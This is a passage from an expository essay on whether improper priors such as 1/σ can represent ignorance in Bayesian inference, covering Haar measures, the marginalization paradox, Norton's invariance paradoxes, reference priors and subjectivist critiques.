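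However, this transformation rescales only the deviations from μ, so we cannot apply it to data without knowing μ. Take the readings 9, 10 and 11, with a = 2 and b = 0. If μ is 10 they become 8, 10 and 12, and if μ is 9 they become 9, 11 and 13. A change of unit or origin does not work this way, since going from centimetres to millimetres multiplies the mean as well as the scatter. The primed problem is another experiment with a different amount of scatter, whereas the two observers with different watches described the same events in different units. Jaynes defines ignorance verbally as a state that no shift of location or change of scale alters. This definition fits an ordinary change of unit and origin at least as well, and invariance under that change leads to 1/σ².

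Jaynes's group, which shifts μ and rescales σ independently, makes good sense when μ and σ belong to different things. If μ is the length of a rod and σ the typical error of a gauge, we can swap the gauge for one with errors twice as large without changing the rod, and someone who knows nothing about gauges should not care which one we used. The group makes less sense for heights in an unfamiliar species, where the mean and the spread both describe the same animals, and a species twice as large would have both doubled. Jaynes's transformations also commute with each other, so their left and right measures coincide, and his choice of group removes the ambiguity between the two.

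### Reference points, limits and coverage

Other arguments for 1/σ keep the ordinary group. Villegas gives one by replacing the reference length in his argument with a reference curve. We can describe a normal distribution by its mean and standard deviation, or equally by its upper quartile, μ + 0.674σ, and its probable error, 0.674σ. Changing from one description to the other is multiplication from the right. If we put a measure on the transformations and require the resulting measure on the parameters not to depend on the reference curve, we get the right Haar measure. Villegas (1981), in *Inner Statistical Inference II*, calls the prior selected by such a principle the inner prior and regards it as representing ignorance. As with the reference length, the argument no longer rules out the left Haar measure if we ignore constant factors, since that measure changes only by a factor of 1/0.674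 between the two descriptions.

The argument from limits is stronger. For a single scale, 1/σ is the only relatively invariant prior whose posteriors can be approximated with high probability by posteriors from proper priors. Stone (1970) extended his 1965 work to a general theorem in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Convergence in Probability to Invariant Posterior Distributions*. He proved that an invariant posterior is a limit in probability of posteriors from proper priors if and only if it comes from the right Haar measure and the group has a sequence of proper priors that right multiplication changes less and less.

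We can build such a sequence here by restricting the density 1/σ to σ between 1/R and R and μ between −M and M, with M much larger than R. Multiplying from the right moves μ by at most bR, which is small compared with M, and moves ln σ by ln a, which is small compared with the range of ln σ, so the region hardly changes. If we cut off 1/σ² in the same way, about 90% of the probability falls between σ = 1/R and σ = 10/R, where the cut-off affects the posterior however large R is. By Stone's theorem, no other way of cutting off 1/σ² avoids this problem.

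The argument from coverage is the easiest to check by hand. Suppose we make two observations and ask whether μ lies between them. Whatever μ and σ are, each observation is equally likely to fall above or below μ, so μ lies between them half the time. The prior 1/σ gives this event a posterior probability of exactly 1/2. The prior 1/σ² gives it 1/√2, or about 0.71, so someone who repeatedly used that prior to conclude that μ lies between the observations would expect to be wrong about 29% of the time but would be wrong about half the time.

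According to Kass and Wasserman, Charles Stein is essentially responsible for the general result that, in models built on a group, posterior probabilities and repeated-sampling frequencies agree under the right Haar measure. The intervals for a single scale were exact for the same reason. *On Bayesian credible sets in restricted parameter space problems and lower bounds* (2012) states it for a pivot, a combination of data and parameters whose distribution does not depend on the parameters. For the correlation between two normal quantities, *Objective priors for the bivariate normal model* (2008) proves that, within a two-parameter family of priors, only the right Haar prior gives one-sided intervals exact coverage.

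These are good reasons to use 1/σ, but they concern how the posteriors behave, and the prior can still depend on how we record the data. Kass and Wasserman report an example of McCullagh's with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If x has a Cauchy distribution with location μ and scale σ, then 1/x has one with location μ/(μ² + σ²) and scale σ/(μ² + σ²). Someone who records x would use the prior 1/σ. Someone who records 1/x and applies the same rule gets, after translation back to μ and σ,

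1/(σ(μ² + σ²)),

which is a different measure. The left Haar measure gives 1/σ² in both cases. Ratios of normal quantities with mean zero have Cauchy distributions, and it is often arbitrary which quantity we divide by which. Jeffreys had argued that ignorance of a quantity is also ignorance of its reciprocal, and here the density he preferred fails a version of that test while the one he rejected passes.

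### The marginalization paradox

In 1972 Stone and Philip Dawid found that two correct-looking calculations from an improper prior could contradict each other. Dawid, Stone and Zidek (1973), in *Marginalization paradoxes in Bayesian and structural inference*, developed the finding at length. One of the original examples has two waiting times, x and y, measured by a clock of unknown speed. Both are exponentially distributed. The mean of y is θ times the mean of x, and φ is the unknown rate for y in the clock's units. The joint density is

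θφ² e^(−φ(θx + y)).

Suppose that a fair coin has set θ to either 1 or 4, and that two statisticians, B₁ and B₂, want to know which.

B₂ uses only the ratio z = y/x. The speed of the clock cancels in the ratio, whose density is θ/(θ + z)². If z = 2, this is 1/9 for both values of θ, so B₂ gives each a probability of 1/2. B₁ uses x and y and, knowing nothing about φ, gives it a flat prior. Integrating over φ yields

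2θ/(θx + y)³ = 2θ/(x³(θ + z)³).

The factor x³ cancels, so B₁'s answer also depends only on z. For z = 2 the weights are proportional to 1/27 and 1/54, so B₁ assigns probability 2/3 to θ = 1.

| Ratio z | Probability that θ = 1, B₁ | Probability that θ = 1, B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

B₁ and B₂ use the same prior for θ, and their answers conflict even though both depend on the same number, z. Dawid and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with a proper prior for φ. If B₁'s answer depends on z alone, averaging it over the rest of the data must give B₂'s answer, but the averaging requires the total probability to be finite.

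B₁ is the one who is wrong. Suppose he buys tickets that pay $1 if θ = 1, at a price equal to his own probability. The coin makes the tickets worth 50 cents on average, but he pays an average of about 63 cents, whatever the speed of the clock. Stone, Dawid and Zidek, in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, offer to take increasingly large bets against anyone who follows B₁. They regret the word "paradox" because it suggested that a closer look would reconcile the two answers, and they would now call the conflict an inconsistency.

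If B₁ had used the prior 1/φ, the integral would have been θ/(θx + y)², and he would have agreed with B₂. The relatively invariant priors φ^(a−1) give an exponent of 2 + a, so only 1/φ (a = 0) removes the conflict. When a scale is the only nuisance parameter, the paradox therefore counts in favour of the 1/x prior.

Some writers blame B₂'s method. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) points out that B₁'s joint measure gives infinite mass to every range of z, so it has no conditional distribution given z alone. It concludes that the step from "depends only on z" to "is the posterior given z" is invalid. Stone and colleagues answer that B₂ never takes this step, since he starts from z and its known distribution. The objection also fails to distinguish good priors from bad ones, because ranges of z also have infinite mass under dφ/φ, where the two answers agree.

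### Jaynes's reply and two kinds of limit

Jaynes saw the paradox as a threat to the consistency of probability theory and fought it for years. In Wallstrom's summary, Jaynes replied that Dawid and colleagues had reasoned intuitively about infinite quantities, and that a careful passage to the limit would show that B₁ and B₂ had used different prior information, so their disagreement was to be expected. Wallstrom notes that nobody seems to have done this limiting analysis. In the clock example, B₁'s only extra information is his prior for φ, which B₂ does not need. Jaynes could have answered more simply that his invariance argument gives B₁ the prior 1/φ, which removes the conflict in this case.

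Both sides agreed that an improper prior means something only as a limit of proper ones. Wallstrom traces their disagreement to the kind of limit they used. Jaynes held the data fixed and let the prior widen, while Stone asked whether the approximation is good for the data that each proper prior leads us to expect.

Wallstrom illustrates the difference with an example of Stone's. An observation x is normal with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the prior for θ is e^θ, so Bayes's theorem gives a posterior centred on x + 1. This prior can be approximated by normal distributions with mean n and variance n. For any fixed x, their posteriors approach the one centred on x + 1 as n grows. But with n = 10,000 we should expect x to be within a few hundred of 10,000, and if x is 10,000 the posterior is centred on 10,000 rather than 10,001. The formula x + 1 is accurate only for values of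 x near zero, which someone with that normal prior would almost never see.

B₁'s flat prior has the same fault. If φ has an exponential prior with mean 1/λ, the posterior weight of θ becomes θ/(λ + x(θ + z))³. For fixed x, this approaches B₁'s answer as λ shrinks. But a smaller λ also makes larger rates, and therefore shorter waiting times, more likely. Stone and colleagues show that the distribution of x/λ does not depend on λ, so λ never becomes negligible next to x.

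Wallstrom proved that if a joint posterior is a limit in Stone's sense, so is the marginal posterior, and the contradiction cannot arise. However, few improper priors qualify. The priors for shifts alone and for scales alone do, but the limits do not seem to exist for the group of all invertible linear transformations, which is common in the analysis of several variables at once. Kass and Wasserman cite a proof that the right Haar prior gives incoherent posteriors in the multivariate analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing several groups on several measurements.

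### The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation

The paradox arises even for one normal sample if we ask about θ = μ/σ, the mean in units of the standard deviation. Since μ = θσ, the measure dμ dσ/σ becomes dθ dσ, which is flat in σ for every θ, just as B₁'s prior was flat in φ. The posterior for θ depends only on the ratios of the observations, and the distribution of those ratios depends only on θ, but no prior on θ combines with that distribution to give that posterior. The left Haar measure dμ dσ/σ² becomes dθ dσ/σ, so B₁ and B₂ agree about μ/σ under the prior 1/σ², although 1/σ is the prior that gives the right degrees of freedom for μ.

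The density 1/σ still avoids contradiction as a limit of Stone's kind, but the limit makes it hard to regard as a belief. The proper priors that approximate it must hardly change when we replace μ by μ + bσ, which adds b to μ/σ. A distribution that hardly changes under any such shift gives almost no probability to a bounded range. As the approximation improves, the probability that μ/σ lies between −1,000 and 1,000 goes to zero. The conflict occurs at moderate values of μ/σ, to which these priors give almost no probability.

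This does little harm if μ is a position measured from an arbitrary origin. But if μ is the average effect of a drug, zero means no effect, and nobody is almost certain in advance that the effect is more than a thousand standard deviations from zero. Yet using 1/σ for the same trial still gives intervals for μ with exact coverage. Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, distinguish their consistency factor from a probability distribution, so they do not require it to be normalizable or to transform as one.

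## Whether total ignorance can be represented by a measure at all

Every argument for the 1/x prior so far starts from ignorance of a quantity's scale. Its defenders often claim more broadly that it expresses total ignorance, but a totally ignorant person doesn't know other things besides the scale. If each thing she doesn't know corresponds to a change of description that should leave her beliefs unchanged, her beliefs must satisfy many such conditions at once, and there may be no measure that satisfies them all.

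### Wine and water

The mathematician Richard von Mises used a mixture of wine and water to attack the principle of indifference. In his version, the mixture contains between one and two parts of one liquid for each part of the other. The ratio and its reciprocal then have different ranges, so a defender of the principle could say that only one of them is the proper quantity to spread probability over. In Norton's version, discussed earlier, the ratio x of water to wine and its reciprocal both lie between 1/2 and 2, so the defender can't use a difference in range to choose between them.

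Suppose x, the ratio of water to wine in a mixture, lies between 1/2 and 2. If we spread probability evenly over x, there is more water than wine with probability 2/3, because two thirds of the range lies above 1. If we spread it evenly over 1/x, there is more wine than water with probability 2/3. Our information is the same for both liquids, so it supports neither answer. The density must be the same function for x as for 1/x, but a uniform density for x gives a non-uniform density for 1/x.

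Swapping the liquids changes the sign of z = ln x, so the density of z must be symmetric about zero. The density K/x, with K = 1/ln 4, meets this condition because it makes z uniform. So do many others, since we can choose any density for x between 1 and 2, reflect the corresponding density of z about zero to cover x from 1/2 to 1, and divide by the total.

| What we spread evenly | Density of x | Probability that neither liquid exceeds 1.5 times the other |
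|---|---|---|
| ln x | 1/(x ln 4) | 0.58 |
| Fraction of the mixture that is water | 3/(1 + x)² | 0.60 |
| Ratio of the more plentiful liquid to the other | 1/2 above 1, 1/(2x²) below 1 | 0.50 |

All three densities give a probability of 1/2 that there is more water than wine. The fraction of water is at least as natural a description as the logarithm of a ratio, so symmetry between the liquids gives no reason to prefer K/x. Requiring invariance under rescaling of x would single out K/x, but rescaling does not preserve the range from 1/2 to 2.

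### More symmetries than a density can satisfy

The exchange of wine and water permits too many densities, but a few more exchanges of the same kind can leave none. Norton calls this the paradox of invariance. He considers a quantity x about which we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. We could describe it equally well by 1 − x, or by

x′ = 1 − √(2x − x²).

Both formulas keep the range from 0 to 1, reverse its order, and undo themselves when applied twice. They belong to an endless family,

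(λ − x)² + (λ − x′)² = λ² + (λ − 1)²,

with one member for each λ of at least 1. Setting λ = 1 gives the formula with the square root, and 1 − x is the limit as λ grows. Because x and x′ enter the equation in the same way, each description relates to the other exactly as wine relates to water. By Norton's standard, a person who knows nothing else about x must therefore use the same density for x and x′, whichever member of the family connects them.

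Each of the two formulas above maps the values below a number X to the values above the image of X, so the probability below X must equal the probability above each image. For X = 0.5, the images are 0.5 and 0.134. The probability above 0.5 therefore equals the probability above 0.134, so the range between them has probability 0. For X = 0.1, the images are 0.9 and 0.564, and the range between those also has probability 0. As X runs from 0 to 1, these ranges cover every value, so the total probability is 0 instead of 1.

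This proof subtracts one probability from another, so it does not cover improper priors. An improper prior can satisfy both conditions. The two formulas leave the points 0.5 and 0.293 in place, so we can choose any density between those points and use the formulas to copy it over the rest of the range.

A third member of the family rules this out as well. Let F(x) be the mass between 1/2 and x, counted as negative when x is below 1/2. If the density is invariant under an order-reversing formula that takes x to x′, then F(x) + F(x′) is constant, so the formula replaces F with a constant minus F. Applying three such formulas in turn has the same kind of effect, so applying all three again in the same order restores the original value of F. Starting at x = 0.5, two rounds of the formulas for λ = 2, λ = 1 and 1 − x, in that order, give about 0.517. F must therefore be the same at 0.5 and 0.517,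 so there is no mass between them. Almost every other starting point also moves, so the density would have to be zero throughout, and no density, proper or improper, satisfies all three conditions.

The 1/x prior has a similar problem for a positive pure number. The formula x′ = −ln(1 − e^(−x)) maps the positive numbers onto themselves and is its own inverse. It maps the range from 1 to 2 onto the range from 0.145 to 0.459. Under the 1/x prior, the first range has mass 0.69 and the second has mass 1.15. Jeffreys's argument from dimensions excludes this formula for a length, because e^(−x) is meaningless when x is in metres. The argument does not exclude the formula for a ratio or a count, although Jeffreys applied dv/v to these too.

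Nobody describes a proportion by 1 − √(2x − x²), and anyone who knows what a proportion is has good reason to ignore the formula. Such a person already knows that some descriptions suit the quantity better than others, so her ignorance is less than total. She doesn't know the value of something she partly understands, which is the usual situation in science.

### Scales of scales

A different difficulty arises when we know that a pure number x is greater than 1, as with the ratio of a whole to one of its parts. Rescaling no longer turns the problem into an equivalent one, because dividing x by 10 could take it below 1. But ln x can be any positive number. If we also know nothing about the size of ln x, the argument for the 1/x prior applies to ln x, and with y = ln x we get

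dy/y = dx/(x ln x).

Like 1/x, the density 1/(x ln x) passes Jeffreys's test of powers, since raising x to a power only rescales ln x. If x is greater than e, then ln ln x is positive, and the same reasoning applied to it gives 1/(x ln x ln ln x). We can repeat this for as long as the next logarithm is positive.

The choice matters a great deal before we have data. Suppose x lies between 10 and 10¹⁰⁰, and we want the probability that it is below 10¹⁰.

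| Density proportional to | Probability that x is below 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|
| constant | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| 1/x | 0.09 |
| 1/(x ln x) | 0.50 |
| 1/(x ln x ln ln x) | 0.71 |

The prior in each row spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, starting with x, then its order of magnitude, then the order of magnitude of that, and so on. Someone who prefers 1/x to the uniform density because we do not know the order of magnitude of x has to explain why we know enough about that order of magnitude to spread probability evenly over it. When x > 1, x − 1 is also a positive number, and treating its scale as unknown gives the prior 1/(x − 1).

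Continuing the regress indefinitely does not settle the matter, because whether the resulting prior can be normalised depends on the base of the logarithms, and ignorance about x gives no reason to prefer one base. Suppose that at each x we include in the denominator every repeated logarithm greater than 1. With natural logarithms, the ranges 1 to e, e to eᵉ and so on each have mass 1, so the total is infinite. With logarithms to base 2, the corresponding ranges are 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 16, 16 to 65,536 and so on. Each has ln 2 times the mass of the one before, and the total is about 2.26, so we can normalise the prior.

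The regress does not arise for a length that could be any positive number. The logarithm of such a length can be positive or negative, and a change of unit shifts it, so the logarithm is not a positive quantity of unknown scale. The regress would arise if the length had a known minimum. Even then, it would have little effect once data fix the order of magnitude, since the factor it adds, 1/ln x, changes by only 3% between 10¹⁰ and 2 × 10¹⁰.

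### Jaynes on what a problem leaves out

*The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) defends the principle of indifference against Bertrand's best-known paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on whether we spread probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, the angles at which it meets the circle, or the position of its midpoint.

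As with the two observers, Jaynes compared equivalent problems instead of events. The solution must stay the same when any circumstance left out of the problem statement changes. Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's size or exact position. Invariance under a change of size requires the density of the chord's midpoint to be proportional to r^(q−2), where r is the distance from the centre and q is any positive number. Invariance under a small shift of the circle requires q = 1, which gives the answer 1/2. Jaynes and his colleague Charles Tyler tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the predicted distribution.

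The experiment supports the answer for straws, but it is weaker evidence about ignorance. Jaynes explained the agreement by the thrower's lack of skill, since producing any other distribution would take fine control over where the straws land. But no such process produces a single length whose value we don't know. Jaynes also admitted that having no reason to prefer one event to another does not make them happen equally often. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, treats Jaynes as a leading example of trying to resolve the paradox by making the problem well posed, and concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle.

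Near the end of the paper, Jaynes conceded that he did not see how to apply his method to the wine and water problem. He thought the problem might be overdetermined, because its statement omits so much that no distribution could satisfy all the resulting invariances. He considered it a major weakness of statistics that nobody knew how to judge whether a problem was well posed.

Norton points out that this admission is missing from Jaynes's final book (2003), where Jaynes instead dismisses "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a problem. Norton calls that circular, because the only sign of vagueness is that Jaynes's method fails. But Jaynes had made the remark about vagueness in almost the same words in 1968, five years before the admission, so it was not a late retreat. It also follows from his definition, by which we say what we are ignorant of by listing the operations that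 turn the problem into an equivalent one.

How fully Jaynes's method determines the prior depends on the list of operations known to yield an equivalent problem. If the group of operations has as many parameters as there are unknown quantities, it usually fixes the prior. With too few operations, part of the prior remains free. For an unknown mean and standard deviation, for example, invariance under changes of scale alone gives k(μ)/σ, where k can be any function. With too many operations, there may be no invariant prior. The 1/x prior expresses what we believe when we know that rescaling yields an equivalent problem and know nothing else. Someone who knows only that a quantity is positive has no such list, so the method gives her no prior.

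### Giving up additivity

Norton, by contrast, thinks the conditions on ignorance are correct and the mistake is to assume a probability distribution must satisfy them. Keynes imagined a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Indifference among the three gives France a probability of 1/3, but if we merge the last two into the British Isles, indifference gives France 1/2. Norton keeps both judgements of indifference and drops the probabilities. France is as credible as Ireland, and also as credible as "Ireland or Great Britain", so all these claims must have the same degree of belief, which he calls I.

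He reaches the same result through negation. Suppose we expect a coded message and have assigned a degree of belief to the message each code number stands for. We then learn that we had the wrong codebook and number 6 means "not sea" instead of "sea". If we know nothing about the matter, this gives us no reason to change our belief in message 6, so we must believe "sea" and "not sea" equally. Because a claim cannot be less credible than one that implies it, the equality extends to all the other messages. Only three degrees remain: certainty for what must be true, complete disbelief for what cannot be true, and I for everything else.

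For an unknown length, Norton's state would assign the same degree, I, to "between 1 and 2 metres", "between 1 millimetre and 1 kilometre", "more than 1 metre" and "less than 1 metre". No change of unit or description can alter this, so the state avoids both the paradox of invariance and the regress of scales.

Norton's state of ignorance has serious drawbacks. Its degrees of belief are not additive, and Norton acknowledges that Bayesian updating does not work on it, so it gives no posterior when we measure the length. It is also a poor guide to choice. Anyone should prefer a ticket that pays if the length is between 1 millimetre and 1 kilometre to one that pays the same if it is between 1 and 2 metres, because the first pays whenever the second does. Equal degrees of belief give no reason for this preference, although we could still justify it by the fact that one claim implies the other.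 Norton thinks the state is useful for reasoning about physical systems whose laws do not determine what happens next.

Other proposals keep numbers but weaken the rules of probability. In the theory of belief functions developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, a person ignorant about a claim gives belief 0 to the claim and 0 to its negation, but 1 to the claim that one or the other is true. Norton objects that a belief of 0 means ignorance if the negation also has 0 but disbelief if the negation has 1, so we cannot interpret it without knowing the belief in the negation.

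We could also represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions. The set of all distributions on the positive numbers stays the same under any redescription that maps those numbers onto themselves, and the probability that a length falls between any two positive values can be anything from 0 to 1. Norton objects that each distribution in the set still obeys the rules for adding probabilities, which ignorance does not. If we give each claim the probability of its negation, three equally probable countries get 2/3 each, which is not a probability distribution. But the limits of 0 and 1 are the same for a claim and its negation, so someone who uses only these limits can ignore the objection.

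The harder problem with representing ignorance by the set of all distributions is learning from data. Suppose we watch a radioactive source for a minute and see three events. For every rate, the set includes a distribution that puts all its probability on that rate, and no data can change that distribution. The probability that the rate is between 1 and 10 per minute therefore still ranges from 0 to 1.

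A smaller set does not remove the problem. The set of all log-uniform distributions that cover 100 factors of ten is scale invariant, because a change of unit turns each member into another member. No single member is scale invariant, but each has a finite total. After three events, the members that extend well beyond the plausible rates in both directions give a probability of about 0.92 to a rate between 1 and 10 per minute, while the member that starts at 100 per minute gives it zero. We could discard members that made the data extremely improbable, but we would need a rule for setting the threshold. Excluding them before seeing the data would use knowledge of the scale.

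### Priors as conventions

Jeffreys eventually settled for less than a true representation of ignorance. In the first edition of *Scientific Inference* (1931), he held that a proposition has only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong. According to Kass and Wasserman, he later dropped this passage and treated the initial assignment of probabilities as a matter of convention. In 1955 he wrote that if several methods turned out to be equally good, scientists could choose one by international agreement, as they do for units of measurement. He replied "but who needs a definition?" when Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely.

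Treating 1/σ as a convention lets two laboratories that both use it compare their posteriors without arguing about their priors. It also makes sense of Jeffreys's willingness to overrule his own general rule when it gave the wrong degrees of freedom, since we can revise a convention that works badly. However, we cannot then cite agreement on 1/σ as evidence that it is what an ignorant person believes. Jeffreys still thought that an investigator has no opinion at some stages of inquiry, and in many cases he looked for a single best rule.

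A conventional prior can also come to be treated as doctrine. In *Jeffreys Priors versus Experienced Physicist Priors*, Giulio D'Agostini (1998) quotes a *Physical Review* paper that gave 1/μ as a common noninformative prior for a positive quantity, then said that a uniform prior "has no basis that we know of in Bayesian theory". D'Agostini objects that people who presented themselves in a prestigious journal as understanding the Bayesian approach well had, on that basis, discouraged others from using it. He feared that recommending standard priors uncritically would discredit Bayesian methods, as the abuse of uniform priors had done a century earlier.

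### Reference priors

In *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997), a published conversation, the statistician José Bernardo says that any prior reflects some form of knowledge, so he does not try to describe ignorance. His reference prior describes the state of knowledge in which the data would have the greatest influence on the answer. More exactly, it maximises the missing information, the amount that unlimited repetition of the experiment would be expected to teach us about the quantity of interest.

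If a quantity has two possible values and enough repetitions of an experiment will reveal which is true, we have the most to learn when we start with a probability of 1/2 for each. For a continuous quantity, we can similarly spread the prior evenly over the values that the experiment can tell apart. If we estimate a standard deviation σ from 50 normal observations with a known mean, the typical error is about σ/10, so the experiment can distinguish about seven steps between 1 and 2, and the same number between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200. Giving each step equal weight makes the prior proportional to 1/σ. This derivation depends on how the experiment's precision varies with σ, and not on units or on what an ignorant person believes.

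Because it depends on the experiment and on the question, the reference prior can change while our knowledge stays the same. For a normal sample, it is 1/σ if we want to know μ or σ. If we want to know φ = μ/σ, the reference prior in terms of φ and σ is

1/(σ√(2 + φ²)),

which is a different measure and avoids the marginalization paradox. If the prior described a state of mind, asking a new question should not alter it. Bernardo accepts this. A reference posterior, he says, answers a "what if" question: what could we conclude if our prior knowledge were such that the data dominated? He regards probability as personal belief, and says that he would not always be prepared to bet on a reference posterior. Improper priors do not trouble him, since he does not interpret them as probability distributions and asks only that the posteriors be proper and sensible.

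Objective Bayesians still hold this view. In *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, a talk for the 2025 Objective Bayes conference in Athens, James Berger argues that we should derive a separate objective prior for each parameter of interest. One of his examples has three observations that could each fall into any of 1,000 categories. Two fall into the same category. Jeffreys's general rule adds half an imaginary observation to every category, or 500 in all, so the category with two observations gets a posterior probability of 2.5/503, about 0.005. If we care only about that category, the reference prior adds half an imaginary observation to it and half to all the others combined, which gives 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

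Bernardo and Berger have abandoned the idea that each model has a single objective prior, but Berger, in his talk, still defends objective priors as a method and judges them by how their posteriors perform. A contributor to a blog discussion, *the rise and fall of bayesian statistics* (2025), recalls that people once thought objective priors would soon be found, until Bernardo and Berger declared that there was no such thing. This is a fair account only of the single prior for each model.

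### Subjectivists and experienced measurers

Subjectivists such as de Finetti and Savage have, as Kass and Wasserman put it, no pressing need for a way of expressing ignorance, because they think a person's degrees of belief must be coherent but need no further justification. Jeffreys thought that unequal probabilities for two hypotheses need a definite reason. A subjectivist agrees that they express more confidence in one hypothesis, but doesn't think that this confidence needs special justification. If she is unsure about a length, she chooses a wide distribution, and its centre and width are part of her opinion.

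The subjectivist Joseph Kadane (2006), responding to Berger's defence of objective methods, argued that they are not objective, because the choice of model is subjective, and not Bayesian, because the prior depends on data that might have been observed but were not. He wanted statisticians to take scientific responsibility for the whole model. Bernardo replies to such criticism that comparing a reference posterior with the posterior from someone's own prior shows how much of a conclusion is due to her initial opinions.

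D'Agostini's objection to the prior 1/σ is practical. If two measurements of a page's length differ by 0.3 mm, the prior gives a 99.9% probability interval for the true length that extends about 9.5 cm on either side of their average. (D'Agostini gives 9.5 cm as the interval's width, but it is half the width.) He says any carpenter would laugh at this, because nobody who measures a page with a ruler thinks that errors of 10 cm or a thousandth of a millimetre are as plausible as errors of 1 mm.

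He suggests a lognormal prior for σ instead, so that ln σ is normally distributed. If the prior is centred on 1 mm and ln σ has a standard deviation of 0.4, σ lies between about 0.5 and 2.2 mm with about 95% probability. The same two measurements then give a 99.9% interval that extends roughly 3.5 mm on either side. Nearly all of the difference between the two intervals comes from the experience that the 1/σ prior ignores.

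D'Agostini still accepts the 1/x form for some measurements. He thinks a flat density for the logarithm is suitable when the order of magnitude of a positive quantity is really unknown. His later review, *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, gives the example of searches for rare events such as proton decay, where physicists may be indifferent over several orders of magnitude of the rate. They are not indifferent over all of them, because if protons decayed fast enough there would be no stars or life. His prior is a log-uniform distribution with limits, so it represents some knowledge as well as ignorance.

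Berger has been equally critical of some who call themselves subjectivists. In a remark quoted in the blog post *Irony and Bad Faith* (2012), he complains of people who use "weakly informative" priors that give ridiculous answers, so that subjectivism becomes "a shield to hide ignorance". Few users of the vague gamma prior, which strongly favours values near zero, would defend it as their own opinion. In *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (Berger, 2006), he was also wary of casual objective methods and recommended confidence only in formal ones.

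Experts can also underestimate their own errors. Berger's 2025 talk cites a folklore among Bayesians that people asked for the likely error of an estimate give an answer at least three times too small. His example is Cepheids, pulsating stars that astronomers use to measure distances. The astronomers had published a variance for each observation and considered these variances very accurate. Berger and his colleagues multiplied them all by an unknown factor τ², gave that factor the prior 1/τ², and estimated it from the data as about 2 in one study and about 4 in another. The astronomers had not claimed to be ignorant of τ², since they had in effect taken it to be 1. The 1/x prior was useful because it gave that confident opinion no weight.
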